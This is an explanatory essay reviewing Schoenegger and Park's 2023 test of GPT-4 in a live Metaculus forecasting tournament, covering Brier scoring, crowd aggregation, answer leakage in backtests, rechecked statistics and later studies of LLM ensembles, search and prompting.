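# Schoenegger and Park's test of GPT-4 in a live forecasting tournament

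## Forecasting tournaments and why a language model was tested in one

In a forecasting tournament, people assign probabilities to future events and earn points once the outcomes are known. In 2023 Philipp Schoenegger of the London School of Economics and Peter S. Park of MIT entered GPT-4 in one. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's leading large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to continue text. Their paper, *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities* (2023), reports that GPT-4 forecast far less accurately than the human crowd. How much this result shows about GPT-4 depends on the contest's rules, the scoring, and who the humans were.

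### How Metaculus runs a tournament

The tournament took place on Metaculus, an online platform where members of the public forecast events in politics, science, technology and health. Staff write many of the questions, and any user can propose others. Moderators pick the best proposals and edit them. Each question has resolution criteria, a written rule for deciding the answer, which Metaculus describes as "akin to a legal contract".

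The exact wording of a forecasting question matters. One question in the 2023 tournament asked whether the US House of Representatives would vote before October 1 on a Republican-introduced resolution to remove its Speaker, Kevin McCarthy. The House voted McCarthy out on October 3, after the deadline. A forecaster who had foreseen his removal and put 90% on this question would still have been badly wrong.

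Only the platform's administrators can resolve a question by declaring its outcome. If reports conflict about what happened, they resolve it as Ambiguous, and if events overturn one of its premises, they annul it. Ambiguous and annulled questions don't count towards anyone's score. Until a question closes, forecasters can change their probabilities as news comes in, and Metaculus publishes the median of their forecasts, giving extra weight to recent ones. The platform hides this median for an opening period on many tournament questions. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that people could otherwise get decent scores by copying it. The most accurate forecasters share a cash prize.

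### The Brier score

Schoenegger and Park measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across all questions. Lower scores are better, with 0 for a perfect record and 1 for being certain of the wrong answer every time.

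Squaring the error means that forecasters get their best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* but reports *f*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which equals *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when *f* equals *p*.

Answering 50% to every question earns a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is the no-information baseline. Some people do worse than that baseline strategy. The blog Astral Codex Ten runs a yearly prediction contest, and its *Who Predicted 2022* (2023) reports that 11% of 508 entrants did worse than they would have by answering 50% throughout. (The contest used a logarithmic score on which lower was better. A constant 50% earned 40.21, and perfect foresight would have earned 0.) They did worse because they were overconfident.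 On the Brier score, a 90% forecast that turns out wrong earns 0.81, more than three times the score for a 50% forecast.

On other question sets the same baseline is far too easy to beat. If every event on a list has a 5% chance, a forecaster who always answers 5% can expect a score of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 without any insight into which events will happen. A Brier score therefore means little unless the reader knows what the questions were. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the score ranks two forecasters oddly. Half the questions are coin-flips and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but does no better than chance on the coin-flips scores 0.125, which is worse than the score of about 0.1 for one who knows only the base rate of the rare events but has a modest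 edge on the coin-flips. Comparing two forecasters on identical questions, as Schoenegger and Park did, removes the worst of this problem, though the choice of questions still affects the size of the gap.

Metaculus ranks forecasters using the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened, which punishes confident mistakes much more harshly than the Brier score does. The researchers calculated the Brier scores in the GPT-4 paper themselves, so those scores are not tournament standings.

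### Why the crowd is hard to beat

The human standard in the study was the crowd median, the middle value of all the human forecasts on a question at a given time. On a single yes-or-no question the median has no magic. If the event happens, everyone who gave it a higher probability than the median did better, and that is about half the crowd. The advantage appears over many questions, because the people in the better half keep changing. Suppose three forecasters face three events, all of which happen:

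| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 90% | 70% | 30% | 0.197 |
| Forecaster B | 30% | 90% | 70% | 0.197 |
| Forecaster C | 70% | 30% | 90% | 0.197 |
| Median | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.090 |

None of the three forecasters in this small crowd is good at judging when to be confident. The median avoids each one's worst mistake and scores better than all three. Real crowds are messier, but the same mechanism seems to apply. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) report in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* that the gain from averaging forecasts, compared with a typical individual, comes almost entirely from cancelling noise.

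The size of the gain varies. In the 2022 blog contest, the average of all entries landed at the 84th percentile of entrants. A year later, with about 3,300 people in the main round, it reached the 95th, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024), and Metaculus' own weighted aggregate reached the 99.5th. But *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) examined professional economists' forecasts of economic indicators and found that the crowd beat most of its members in fewer than 70% of the experiments. The median therefore usually has an advantage, but not always, and most reliably over a long list of questions. Even so, a crowd median is much harder for a single forecaster to beat than the typical person in that crowd.

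Some people are reliably good at forecasting. Between 2011 and 2015, the research arm of the US intelligence community paid five university groups to compete at forecasting hundreds of geopolitical events, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea. The winning group, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers and each year put the most accurate 2%, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams. If they had only been lucky, their accuracy would have fallen back towards the average the following year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, an earlier paper from the project, reports that this did not happen in either of two successive years.

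Even a superforecaster's individual predictions are noisy. The median superforecaster in the blog contests outscored 84% of entrants for 2022 but only 70% for 2023. Averaging the forecasts of twelve superforecasters raised the 2022 figure to the 97th percentile. For later claims that an AI system forecasts "like a superforecaster", it therefore matters whether the system is being compared with individual superforecasters or with their average.

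### The argument for a live test

By 2023 LLMs were passing bar exams and medical licensing exams, but Schoenegger and Park start by questioning what those passes showed. An LLM learns from an enormous body of text from the internet. When it correctly answers an exam question in organic chemistry, it may have learned the chemistry, or the question and its answer may have been in the training text. The exam score alone is not enough to tell which happened. In an article for a general audience, Schoenegger and Park compare the second case to a student who aces an exam by memorising past papers.

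Unlike an exam, a live forecasting test records answers before anyone, including the people who will mark them, knows the outcome, so an LLM's training text cannot contain the correct answers. If an LLM does well on such questions, its success must come from something that carries over to new cases. Schoenegger and Park admit that the line between recalling training data and generalising from it is hard to draw exactly, since whatever understanding an LLM has also came from that data, but they care about whether the ability generalises.

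The argument holds up well for high scores, though a model can take shortcuts other than memorising answers. An LLM that can see the crowd's forecast can repeat it, and Paleka and colleagues warn that a claim to match human forecasters may then be circular. Luck can also produce a high score when many outcomes depend on one event. The winner of the 2022 blog contest admitted trying to maximise the chance of coming first, which included betting heavily on a Russian invasion of Ukraine and its effects on inflation and asset prices. The winner thought those forecasts would have been much worse than average if Russia had not invaded.

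The argument is weaker when a model scores low. Every LLM's training data stop at a cutoff date, while the people on Metaculus read each day's news. One tournament question was whether Mohamed Bazoum, the president of Niger, would return to power before August 31, 2023. An able analyst who had read no news for two years would not have known that Bazoum had lost power, and would have had only the question's background notes to work from. A poor forecast from that analyst would be weak evidence about the analyst's reasoning.

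Schoenegger and Park name GPT-4's training cutoff as a possible cause of its low score, and they gave it background text from Metaculus to reduce the effect. Their abstract also suggests that GPT-4 did badly because it could not have memorised the answers, as it may have on other tests. A live test rules out memorised answers as the cause of a high score, but a low score could still come from either weak reasoning or missing information. Separating those two causes requires an experiment that varies the information given to the model.

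### How answers leak into backtests

Live tests are slow because a forecast can't be scored until its question resolves, and by then there may be a newer model. Most researchers have therefore used backtests, in which they take questions that have already resolved, try to keep the answers from the model, and score its forecasts right away. Keeping the answers from the model is hard. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish leaks through the material a model receives from leaks through its training data. Paleka and colleagues add another kind, in which the choice of questions reveals the answers.

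Their example of this last kind is a question from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows that the test is happening in 2025, and that every question in it has already resolved, can work out that the answer is no without knowing anything about her health. The same flaw occurs in real datasets. At least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset, and at least 10% in another, could be answered just by knowing that they had resolved early.

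Information from after a model's stated cutoff can leak into its training data, because the cutoff is only approximate. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 answered that it had no information about a meeting that year between Presidents Biden and Xi. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, November 15. They caution that the model could have guessed, since newspapers in October had discussed a November visit.

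The largest leaks come from retrieval, which means searching for information to give the model before it forecasts. In a backtest, the researcher sets the search engine to return only pages from before a certain date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked whether that works in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They took 393 resolved Metaculus questions, set Google's date filter to the day each question opened, and collected nearly 39,000 pages. An LLM graded each page for information from after that date, and its grades agreed well with human grades on a sample. For 71% of the questions, at least one page strongly hinted at the answer or stated it, and for 41%, at least one page stated it outright.

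Later information can leak in through ordinary features of web pages. A missile-tracking page first published in 2017 was still receiving updates in 2023. A 2016 article about North Korea contained no later information itself, but the list of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. Omissions can also reveal answers. A CNN timeline of US–Iran conflict ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which revealed the answer to the question of whether there would be one by 2024.

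To measure how leaked answers affect scores, El Lahib and colleagues had the same LLM forecast 93 questions from 2025. With only clean pages it scored 0.242, about the same as with no search and barely better than the no-information baseline. With the strongly leaking pages it scored 0.108. They chose these questions because each had at least one page that gave the answer away, so the inflation over an ordinary set would be smaller, though still enough to make a poor forecaster look like a good one. Paleka and colleagues do not say that published results are wrong. They had good reason not to take the scores on trust, but no proof that fixing the flaws would lower any particular score.

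### What was known before 2023

The main evidence on machine forecasting before GPT-4 came from a fairly careful backtest. In *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) assembled the Autocast dataset from 6,707 questions on Metaculus and two other forecasting sites. They also built an archive of news articles sorted by publication date, so that a model could read only articles published before a question closed. They trained models on questions from before mid-2021 and tested them on questions that resolved in the following year.

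No system came close to the human crowd's accuracy. On true-or-false questions, the best system was right 65% of the time, compared with 92% for the crowd's final forecast and 50% for guessing. On multiple-choice questions, the best system scored 37% and the crowd 81%. Access to the news archive helped somewhat, as the strongest model without it got about 61% of the true-or-false questions right. Larger models also tended to do better, which gave reason to expect progress. Accuracy is a less precise measure than the Brier score because it treats forecasts of 51% and 99% the same, but the gap was too large for a different measure to close.

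These were small models, the largest with 4.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Zou and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion, only to reword questions. An earlier trial had tested GPT-3 itself on Metaculus questions, but Zou and colleagues gave it little weight because nobody had filtered the questions by date and some of the answers would have been in GPT-3's training data. *AutoCast++* (2023), a later system for the same dataset, left out newer LLMs for the same reason. More capable models tended to have more recent training data, which left fewer old questions that could test them fairly. The obvious way to test GPT-4 fairly in the summer of 2023 was to use questions that were still open.

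## How GPT-4 was tested and how it scored

Schoenegger and Park entered GPT-4 in the Metaculus Quarterly Cup, a forecasting contest on current events that ran from July to October 2023 and drew 843 participants. Metaculus promised new questions every week and advertised the Cup to forecasters of all experience levels, so GPT-4 competed against self-selected members of the public rather than a panel of superforecasters.

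### The questions and the prompt

The Cup had 51 questions, and Schoenegger and Park analysed the 23 that had a yes-or-no answer. These included whether India's Chandrayaan-3 mission would land a rover on the moon and whether Vladimir Putin would attend the G20 summit in India. Others were whether the World Health Organization would name the coronavirus variant BA.2.86 a "variant of interest" before October 1, and whether a U2 concert at the Sphere in Las Vegas would take place on September 29. The researchers registered an analysis plan, which makes it harder to try several tests and report only the most striking result.

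Schoenegger and Park queried GPT-4 through its web interface, with a prompt that told it to act as a superforecaster and drew on techniques from research on good human forecasters. Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, printed a similar prompt for the next tournament. That prompt included an instruction to take a deep breath, and it told each model to weigh the reasons for and against, consider how often similar events had happened, and then give a number between 0 and 100.

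GPT-4 also received each question's resolution criteria and background notes from Metaculus. These notes could be detailed. For the question on Kevin McCarthy's removal as Speaker, they covered the 15 ballots his election took in January and quoted the relevant House rules at length. They ended by noting that a journalist claimed on September 19 to have found a draft of the removal motion in a Capitol bathroom. GPT-4 could not search for more information, and Schoenegger and Park did not ask it to update its forecasts later.

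Schoenegger and Park compared GPT-4's forecasts with the crowd median at the end of the day on which GPT-4 answered, because using the crowd's final forecasts would have given the humans weeks of extra news. By then, a median of 37 of the 843 forecasters had answered each question, enough for the crowd effect to operate. This timing removed only part of the humans' advantage, because they could still read that day's news.

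On some questions GPT-4 also saw the crowd's forecast, but the methods section is ambiguous about which ones. Metaculus had announced that many Cup questions would have an "extended hidden period", so the other questions may have had no visible forecast to give it. The ambiguity is a flaw in the reporting, but it can hardly explain GPT-4's low accuracy, because copying the crowd's forecasts would have moved its score towards the crowd's.

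### The scores

GPT-4 did much worse than the crowd on every measure in the paper:

| | GPT-4 | Crowd median |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Brier score (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Standard deviation across questions | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Forecast on the right side of 50% | 16 of 23 | 22 of 23 |
| Forecast closer to the outcome | 5 of 23 | 18 of 23 |

A forecaster who missed by about 45 percentage points on every question would score 0.20, and one who missed by about 26 points would score 0.07. Schoenegger and Park compared the two means with a t-test, which measures the gap between them relative to the spread of the scores. If GPT-4 and the crowd were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand (t(44) = 3.11, p = .003).

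Schoenegger and Park also compared GPT-4 with the no-information baseline of 0.25. GPT-4's mean was slightly better, but the difference could easily be luck (p = .23).

Two further analyses found that GPT-4's accuracy had no detectable relationship with how long a question stayed open, and that GPT-4 did not do detectably better on the questions where it saw the crowd's forecast. Neither result is strong evidence. With 23 questions, a correlation between duration and score has to exceed about 0.41 to be statistically significant, so only a strong relationship would have been detected. The second analysis compared two small groups of questions, and any difference in their difficulty would make it harder to isolate the effect of seeing the crowd's forecast.

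The next tournament offered a better test of the second point. Schoenegger and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a forecast on each of 31 questions, then told it the crowd median and invited it to revise. Its mean Brier score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 (p = .003). Both forecasts were on the same questions, so differences in difficulty could not affect the comparison. GPT-4 could evidently make some use of a crowd forecast, and the absence of an effect in 2023 may be due only to the small sample.

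### Checking the statistics

The calculations in this part do not come from the paper. They are new, and they start from its rounded figures.

The paper doesn't give a margin of error for GPT-4's mean score. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions, 0.18/√23, or about 0.038. With 23 questions, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.07 standard errors on either side of the mean, from about 0.12 to 0.28. The crowd's 0.07 is well outside that range, but the baseline's 0.25 is inside it, and so is 0.15, which would be a respectable score.

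The study shows that GPT-4 was less accurate than the crowd, but it doesn't rule out that GPT-4 was better than answering 50% every time. If GPT-4's true long-run score on such questions was 0.20, a modest improvement on that baseline, a test with 23 questions would have had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting the improvement. Schoenegger and Park would have needed about 100 questions for an 80% chance. With so few questions, one bad forecast can also change the result considerably. A 90% forecast that turns out wrong adds 0.035 to the mean score over 23 questions, which is most of the difference between GPT-4 and the baseline.

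Later researchers have sometimes missed this distinction. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) cites the 2023 study as evidence that single LLMs without retrieval are "near chance". GPT-4's average score was near the baseline, but the data are about as consistent with a moderately useful forecaster as with a useless one.

The interval of 0.12 to 0.28 may be somewhat too narrow. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small tests in which they knew the model's true accuracy, and checked how often the standard interval contained it. Even with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Their simulations scored each answer as right or wrong, so this figure does not carry over directly to Brier scores. For right-or-wrong data they recommend the Wilson interval, which is more reliable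 in small samples. GPT-4 put 16 of its 23 forecasts on the right side of 50%, which gives a Wilson interval of 49% to 84%. On this measure too, GPT-4 seems better than chance, but the evidence is not quite convincing because the interval includes 50%.

The 0.25 baseline may also be the wrong one, because most of the 23 events did not happen. Putin did not attend the summit, for instance, and Ukraine did not retake central Bakhmut. If seven of the 23 events had happened, answering 30% to every question would have scored 0.21, almost the same as GPT-4. Li and colleagues use this kind of baseline, which scores about 0.216 on their 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. It is demanding in one respect, because it uses the actual frequency of "yes" outcomes, which no forecaster knows in advance. Still, it makes GPT-4's small advantage over 0.25 less impressive.

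The comparison with the crowd also has problems, but none overturns the result. Schoenegger and Park treated the two sets of scores as independent samples, as the 44 in t(44) shows, although GPT-4 and the crowd answered the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends taking the difference between two forecasters' scores on each question and testing those differences. When both find the same questions hard, this removes the variation due to difficulty and reduces the standard error. Schoenegger and Park's averages are not enough to run that test, because the reduction depends on how strongly the two sets of scores are correlated, but they are enough to work out the worst case. If GPT-4 had scored worst exactly where the crowd scored best, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.054, and the gap of 0.13 would still be significant (p of about .025).

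A more serious error affects the count of questions on which the crowd came closer to the truth. The crowd was closer on 18 questions and GPT-4 on 5, and Schoenegger and Park report a chi-square of 12.52 for this split, which corresponds to a p-value of about .0004. That number would come out exactly if each question were counted twice, once in a row of 18 wins and 5 losses for the crowd and again in a row of 5 wins and 18 losses for GPT-4. The second row is the first one reversed and adds no information. The appropriate check is a sign test, which gives a probability of about 1% that 23 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 18 to 5. The evidence is a good deal weaker than the paper suggests, but it still supports the paper's conclusion.

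Even the sign test assumes that the 23 questions are independent, but some overlap. After the coup in Gabon in August 2023, one question asked whether General Brice Oligui Nguema would be the country's de facto leader on September 30, and another asked the same about the opposition politician Albert Ondo Ossa. At most one of them could be leader, so a forecaster who got one question right would probably get the other right too. Two more questions concerned the conflict over Nagorno-Karabakh. Miller shows that ignoring such groups can make results look much more precise than they are. On one reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. The groups in the Cup were far smaller. Dropping one question from each pair leaves the crowd with 16 wins out of 21 and a p-value of about .03, assuming it won both dropped questions.

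All these tests concern questions like the ones in the Cup, drawn from a single summer's news. They can't show how GPT-4 would have done on, for example, questions about economic statistics or events several years away.

### The attempt to blend human and machine forecasts

Schoenegger and Park tested whether mixing GPT-4's forecasts with the crowd's would produce better forecasts than either alone. This could have worked, even though GPT-4 was less accurate than the crowd, if its forecasts had reflected information the crowd missed. The combined forecasts scored 0.13, clearly worse than the crowd's 0.07. Schoenegger and Park concluded that models like GPT-4 were unlikely to be worthwhile additions to methods for combining forecasts.

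Schoenegger and Park averaged the two Brier scores rather than the two forecasts. The average of 0.20 and 0.07 has to fall between them, so this method could not show a weaker forecaster helping a stronger one.

Averaging the forecasts themselves works differently. Suppose GPT-4 says 60%, the crowd says 10%, and the event does not happen. GPT-4 scores 0.36 and the crowd 0.01, which average to 0.185. A blended forecast is 35%, and it scores 0.35² = 0.1225. The blend beats the average score because squaring punishes a large error disproportionately, and the blend has no error as large as GPT-4's. For any two forecasts *a* and *b* and an outcome *o*,

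((*a* + *b*)/2 − *o*)² = ½[(*a* − *o*)² + (*b* − *o*)²] − ¼(*a* − *b*)².

The last term is never negative, so a blended forecast always scores at least as well as the average of the two scores, and the gain grows as the forecasters disagree more. In the example they disagree by 50 percentage points, so the gain is ¼ × 0.5² = 0.0625.

In the example the blend is still far worse than the crowd alone, and across the 23 questions an equal blend could not have done much better than the crowd. On a yes-or-no question two forecasts always err in the same direction, both too high if the event does not happen and both too low if it does, so averaging can dilute an error but not cancel it. The blend's best possible score is therefore a quarter of the sum of the two mean scores, or (0.20 + 0.07)/4 = 0.0675. To reach it, on every question either GPT-4 or the crowd would have had to be exactly right,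 with a forecast of 0% or 100%. Schoenegger and Park's method was wrong, but they were right that giving GPT-4 equal weight would not have helped.

Averaging GPT-4's forecasts with the crowd's, with a small weight on GPT-4, might have improved on the crowd alone if GPT-4 tended to do well where the crowd did badly. The summary figures don't show whether it did. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a weighted average in a backtest, using an LLM system that searched for news. The system scored 0.179 and the crowd 0.149, where lower is better. An average that weighted the crowd four times as heavily as the system scored 0.146, slightly better than the crowd alone. They also tried GPT-4 without search, which is closer to what Schoenegger and Park had tested. It scored 0.206, and combining its forecasts with the crowd's gave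 0.150, no improvement on the crowd alone.

More capable systems have since merited more weight in blended forecasts. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) built a system that combines several LLM forecasts made after extensive searching, and compared it with prices on busy prediction markets. The market prices were more accurate than the system, but a blend that gave the system about a third of the weight was more accurate than either.

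LLMs have been worse than a plain average at combining their own forecasts with a crowd's. When Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 the crowd median, its revised forecasts scored 0.14, slightly worse than the 0.13 from averaging its original forecast with the crowd's. Their test of that difference (p = .011) overstates the certainty because it treats three runs on each of 31 questions as 93 independent results. Even so, GPT-4's revisions did no better than the average, although it was also given advice on how much to trust the crowd median.

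## Competing explanations for GPT-4's poor score

GPT-4 may have scored badly because it was poor at reasoning about the future, because it lacked recent news, because its training had made it too cautious, because it was a single forecaster competing against a crowd, or because it was given the wrong prompt. More than one of these may be true. Schoenegger and Park tested one model with one prompt and no search, so it is hard to tell from their data which mattered most. Researchers have since varied the news, the prompt and the number of models.

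### Weak reasoning

Schoenegger and Park leaned towards explaining the score by GPT-4's weak reasoning. They called forecasting "a clear weakness in an otherwise impressive catalogue of LLM capabilities". GPT-4 did no better on questions where it saw the crowd's forecast, and they took this as a sign that the cause lay in the model itself.

There is a good case for their view, because several of the Cup's questions needed little knowledge of the news. One was whether the United States would pass a law on disclosing UFO records before October 1, and another was whether anyone would introduce a bill in India's parliament before September 23 to rename the country Bharat. Legislatures rarely move that fast, and a forecaster who knew only that could have given both a low probability. The prompt even included an instruction to consider how often similar events happen, but GPT-4 still put 7 of its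 23 forecasts on the wrong side of 50%, compared with one for the crowd.

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, a backtest by Halawi and colleagues, adds some support for the weak-reasoning explanation. They gave 14 LLMs the same 914 questions, with background notes but no search. On the simpler of two prompts, scores ranged from 0.208 for the newest GPT-4, the best, to 0.353 for the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2, the worst. Fresher training data don't explain the ranking, since the largest Llama 2 scored 0.283 to the older GPT-4's 0.219 even though its data ran a year later. Some models evidently make better use of the same notes than others. But even the newest GPT-4 trailed the crowd's 0.149, and whether weak reasoning explains that gap depends on how much the gap shrinks when GPT-4 can read the news.

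### Missing information

Many of the Cup's questions arose from events after GPT-4's training cutoff, such as the coup in Niger, a new coronavirus variant and the collapse of the deal that let Ukraine export grain across the Black Sea. Metaculus' background notes were a poor substitute for current news. For example, predicting whether American car workers would strike before September 19 depended mostly on knowing the state of the negotiations.

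Halawi and colleagues built a system to supply the missing news. An LLM turns each question into search queries, partly by breaking it into sub-questions, so a question about an election also leads to searches on campaign finances and the economy. The system uses these queries to retrieve articles from news services, limited to those published before the simulated forecast date. A cheaper model discards irrelevant articles and summarises the rest, and GPT-4 reads the 15 most relevant summaries before it forecasts. The system also uses a second version of GPT-4, which the researchers trained further on reasoning that had produced better forecasts than the crowd's on older questions. It combines three forecasts from each version, giving extreme ones less weight.

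The researchers then removed parts of the system to find out how much each contributed:

| | Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 without search | 0.206 |
| GPT-4 with search | 0.186 |
| Full system, with search and extra training | 0.179 |
| Human crowd | 0.149 |

Search closed about a third of the gap between GPT-4 and the crowd, and the extra training closed about an eighth, leaving just over half. The remaining gap was no smaller on the 275 questions from Metaculus, the closest match to the Cup, where the full system scored 0.134 and the crowd 0.104. Because this was a backtest, leaked answers may have made search look more useful than it was. The lack of news probably did hurt GPT-4, but search improved the score here by 0.020, less than a sixth of GPT-4's deficit in the Cup. News may have helped more on the Cup's questions, which were mostly about fast-moving events.

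Halawi and colleagues also report that their system beat the crowd when it forecast selectively. They kept only forecasts made early in a question's open period, with at least five relevant articles, when the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%. On these forecasts, 22% of the total, the system scored 0.240 and the crowd 0.247. Neither score is much better than that of answering 50% every time, so the system caught up with the crowd mainly on questions the crowd knew little about.

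A live comparison found no benefit from search. In the tournament after the Cup, Schoenegger and colleagues ran GPT-4 with and without Microsoft's Bing search engine, and it scored 0.16 with search and 0.15 without. But each score has a standard error of about 0.02, so a benefit as large as the one in the backtest could easily have gone undetected with 31 questions.

### Hedging

AI companies train chatbots partly on human ratings of their answers, which makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If raters like caution, the model may learn to stay close to 50% whatever the evidence. A forecaster who has good grounds for 90% but answers 65% worsens their expected Brier score on that question by (0.90 − 0.65)² = 0.0625, nearly half of the average gap between GPT-4 and the crowd.

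In an early online comment on the paper, a reader noted that GPT-4's forecasts peaked near 60% and suggested that its training might have taught it to agree, but only weakly, with whatever it was asked.

Schoenegger and Park considered this explanation themselves and measured the spread of the forecasts with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. It was 48% for GPT-4 and 74% for the crowd. When they used the midpoint of the scale instead of the mean, the figures were 42% and 58%. GPT-4's forecasts were less spread out on both measures, but a test for a difference in spread around the midpoint was far from significant (p = .47), and the researchers reported that their data did not support the hypothesis. That test is weak with 23 questions, however. By a rough calculation, it would detect a true difference as large as the observed one less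 than a third of the time.

A more informative check, which is not in the paper, is to work out whether bolder forecasts would have scored better. The published figures fit together if GPT-4's forecasts had a mean of about 44% and a standard deviation of about 21 points, which puts them typically 22 points away from 50%. Let *s* be the distance from 50% towards the truth, negative if the forecast is on the wrong side. The Brier score is then (0.5 − *s*)² = 0.25 − *s* + *s*². The average of *s*² is about 0.047 and GPT-4's average score was 0.20, so the average of *s* must be about 0.097. Stretching every forecast away from 50% by a factor *k* gives an average score of

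0.25 − 0.097*k* + 0.047*k*².

Making all of GPT-4's forecasts bolder would not have helped, because too many were on the wrong side of 50%. The forecasts were typically 22 points from 50%, but they averaged only about 10 points toward the correct outcome when those on the wrong side are counted as negative. If each forecast's distance from 50% is multiplied by *k*, the Brier score is lowest at *k* = 1.03, where it is still 0.20, and rises to 0.21 at *k* = 1.5.

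GPT-4 could still have hedged on the questions it understood while being overconfident on others. Halawi and colleagues found similar hedging in their own system. It rarely gave very low probabilities, so it fell furthest behind the crowd on questions where the crowd was nearly certain. They suspect that safety training made the model hedge, but they did not test a version without it.

### One model against a crowd

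GPT-4 gave one forecast per question, while the human median typically combined 37 forecasts, so a model as good as the typical entrant would probably still have lost to the median. Schoenegger and Park anticipated this objection and replied that an LLM may already benefit from a crowd effect, since its training text comes from so many people. The reply is doubtful, because a crowd gains its advantage when separate errors cancel out, which can't happen with a single forecast from one model. Schoenegger and Park also proposed testing an ensemble, which combines several models' forecasts into one.

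*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* reports a test of 12 LLMs that ran on Metaculus from October 2023 to January 2024. The models ranged from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 to small models from France and China. Schoenegger and colleagues gave them 31 yes-or-no questions, such as whether Hamas would lose control of Gaza before 2024 and whether Bitcoin would reach $40,000. They asked each model three times within 48 hours of a question opening, and used the median of all the answers as the ensemble's forecast. They then compared it with the median human forecast at about the same time, from a tournament with 925 participants.

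The ensemble scored 0.20 and the human crowd 0.19, a difference easily explained by chance (p = .85). The ensemble also beat the no-information baseline of 0.25 (p = .026). The data could not have shown much more than this parity with the crowd. The researchers tested whether the two scores were close, but they could rule out only differences larger than 0.081, a margin they admit is wide. It is wider than the 0.06 gap between the crowd and someone who answered 50% throughout. Going by the crowd's published mean and standard deviation, even a gap that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

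The scores of the individual models make it hard to credit the ensemble with the improvement:

| | July–October 2023 (23 questions) | October 2023–January 2024 (31 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone, without search | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Ensemble of 12 LLMs | not tested | 0.20 |
| Human crowd median | 0.07 | 0.19 |

GPT-4 alone scored better than both crowds, though not by enough to rule out luck. The 95% confidence interval for its score runs from about 0.11 to 0.19, entirely below the baseline, so a single model without search could beat a constant 50% forecast in a live test. The ensemble only matched GPT-4's score from the Cup. The human score changed the most between the tournaments, and adding models to the ensemble cannot have made the people less accurate.

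Much of the LLMs' apparent progress from losing to the human forecasters to matching them must therefore come from differences between the two studies. The later study used new questions, whose outcomes were closer to an even split. The people also had little time to gather information, and on 15 of the 31 questions the researchers recorded the human median before Metaculus had shown it to the forecasters. Schoenegger and colleagues note in the preprint that the later medians they used in a second experiment were more accurate. The prompt had also changed a little, although that could affect only the LLMs.

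In the preprint they also described a "capabilities jump" from single models to crowds of models. They dropped the phrase from the journal version and concede there that they could not show that the ensemble was better than its members. It scored better than 9 of the 12 models, but the differences were not statistically significant. Halawi and colleagues also found no gain over the best model in a much larger backtest. A trimmed average of several models' forecasts scored 0.208, the same as the newest GPT-4 alone. With a prompt that asked for reasons first, the average did worse than GPT-4, scoring 0.224 to its 0.209.

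One likely reason is that a median can't cancel an error that most of the models share. The 12 models' forecasts averaged 57%, although only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened. Schoenegger and colleagues compare this to acquiescence bias, the tendency of people answering surveys to say yes whatever the question. The models also tended to give round numbers, with 38 forecasts of exactly 50% and none of 49% or 51%.

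Human forecasts helped the models more. Claude 2's score improved from 0.22 to 0.15 after it saw the human median, a larger gain than GPT-4's. Both models revised their forecasts more when they had started further from the crowd (the correlations were 0.87 and 0.88). For both, averaging the first forecast with the human median worked better than letting the model revise it. The journal version gives the averaged forecasts a score of 0.12, slightly better than the preprint's wording suggests.

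Comparing one model with a crowd was a demanding test for GPT-4. But these results do not show that an ensemble would have done better in the Cup.

### The prompt

Small changes to a prompt can greatly change an LLM's answers. Asking models to reason step by step had improved their performance on many other tasks, so it was reasonable to suspect that GPT-4 could forecast better with a different prompt.

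Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested this on 100 questions that resolved in December 2024. They compared a control prompt, which simply asked for a probability, with 37 variations on it across four LLMs. These are some of the estimated effects on the Brier score, where a negative number is an improvement:

| Instruction | Change in Brier score |
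|---|---|
| Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 |
| Start from the historical frequency of similar events | −0.011 |
| Take a deep breath | −0.005 |
| Act as a superforecaster | −0.001 |
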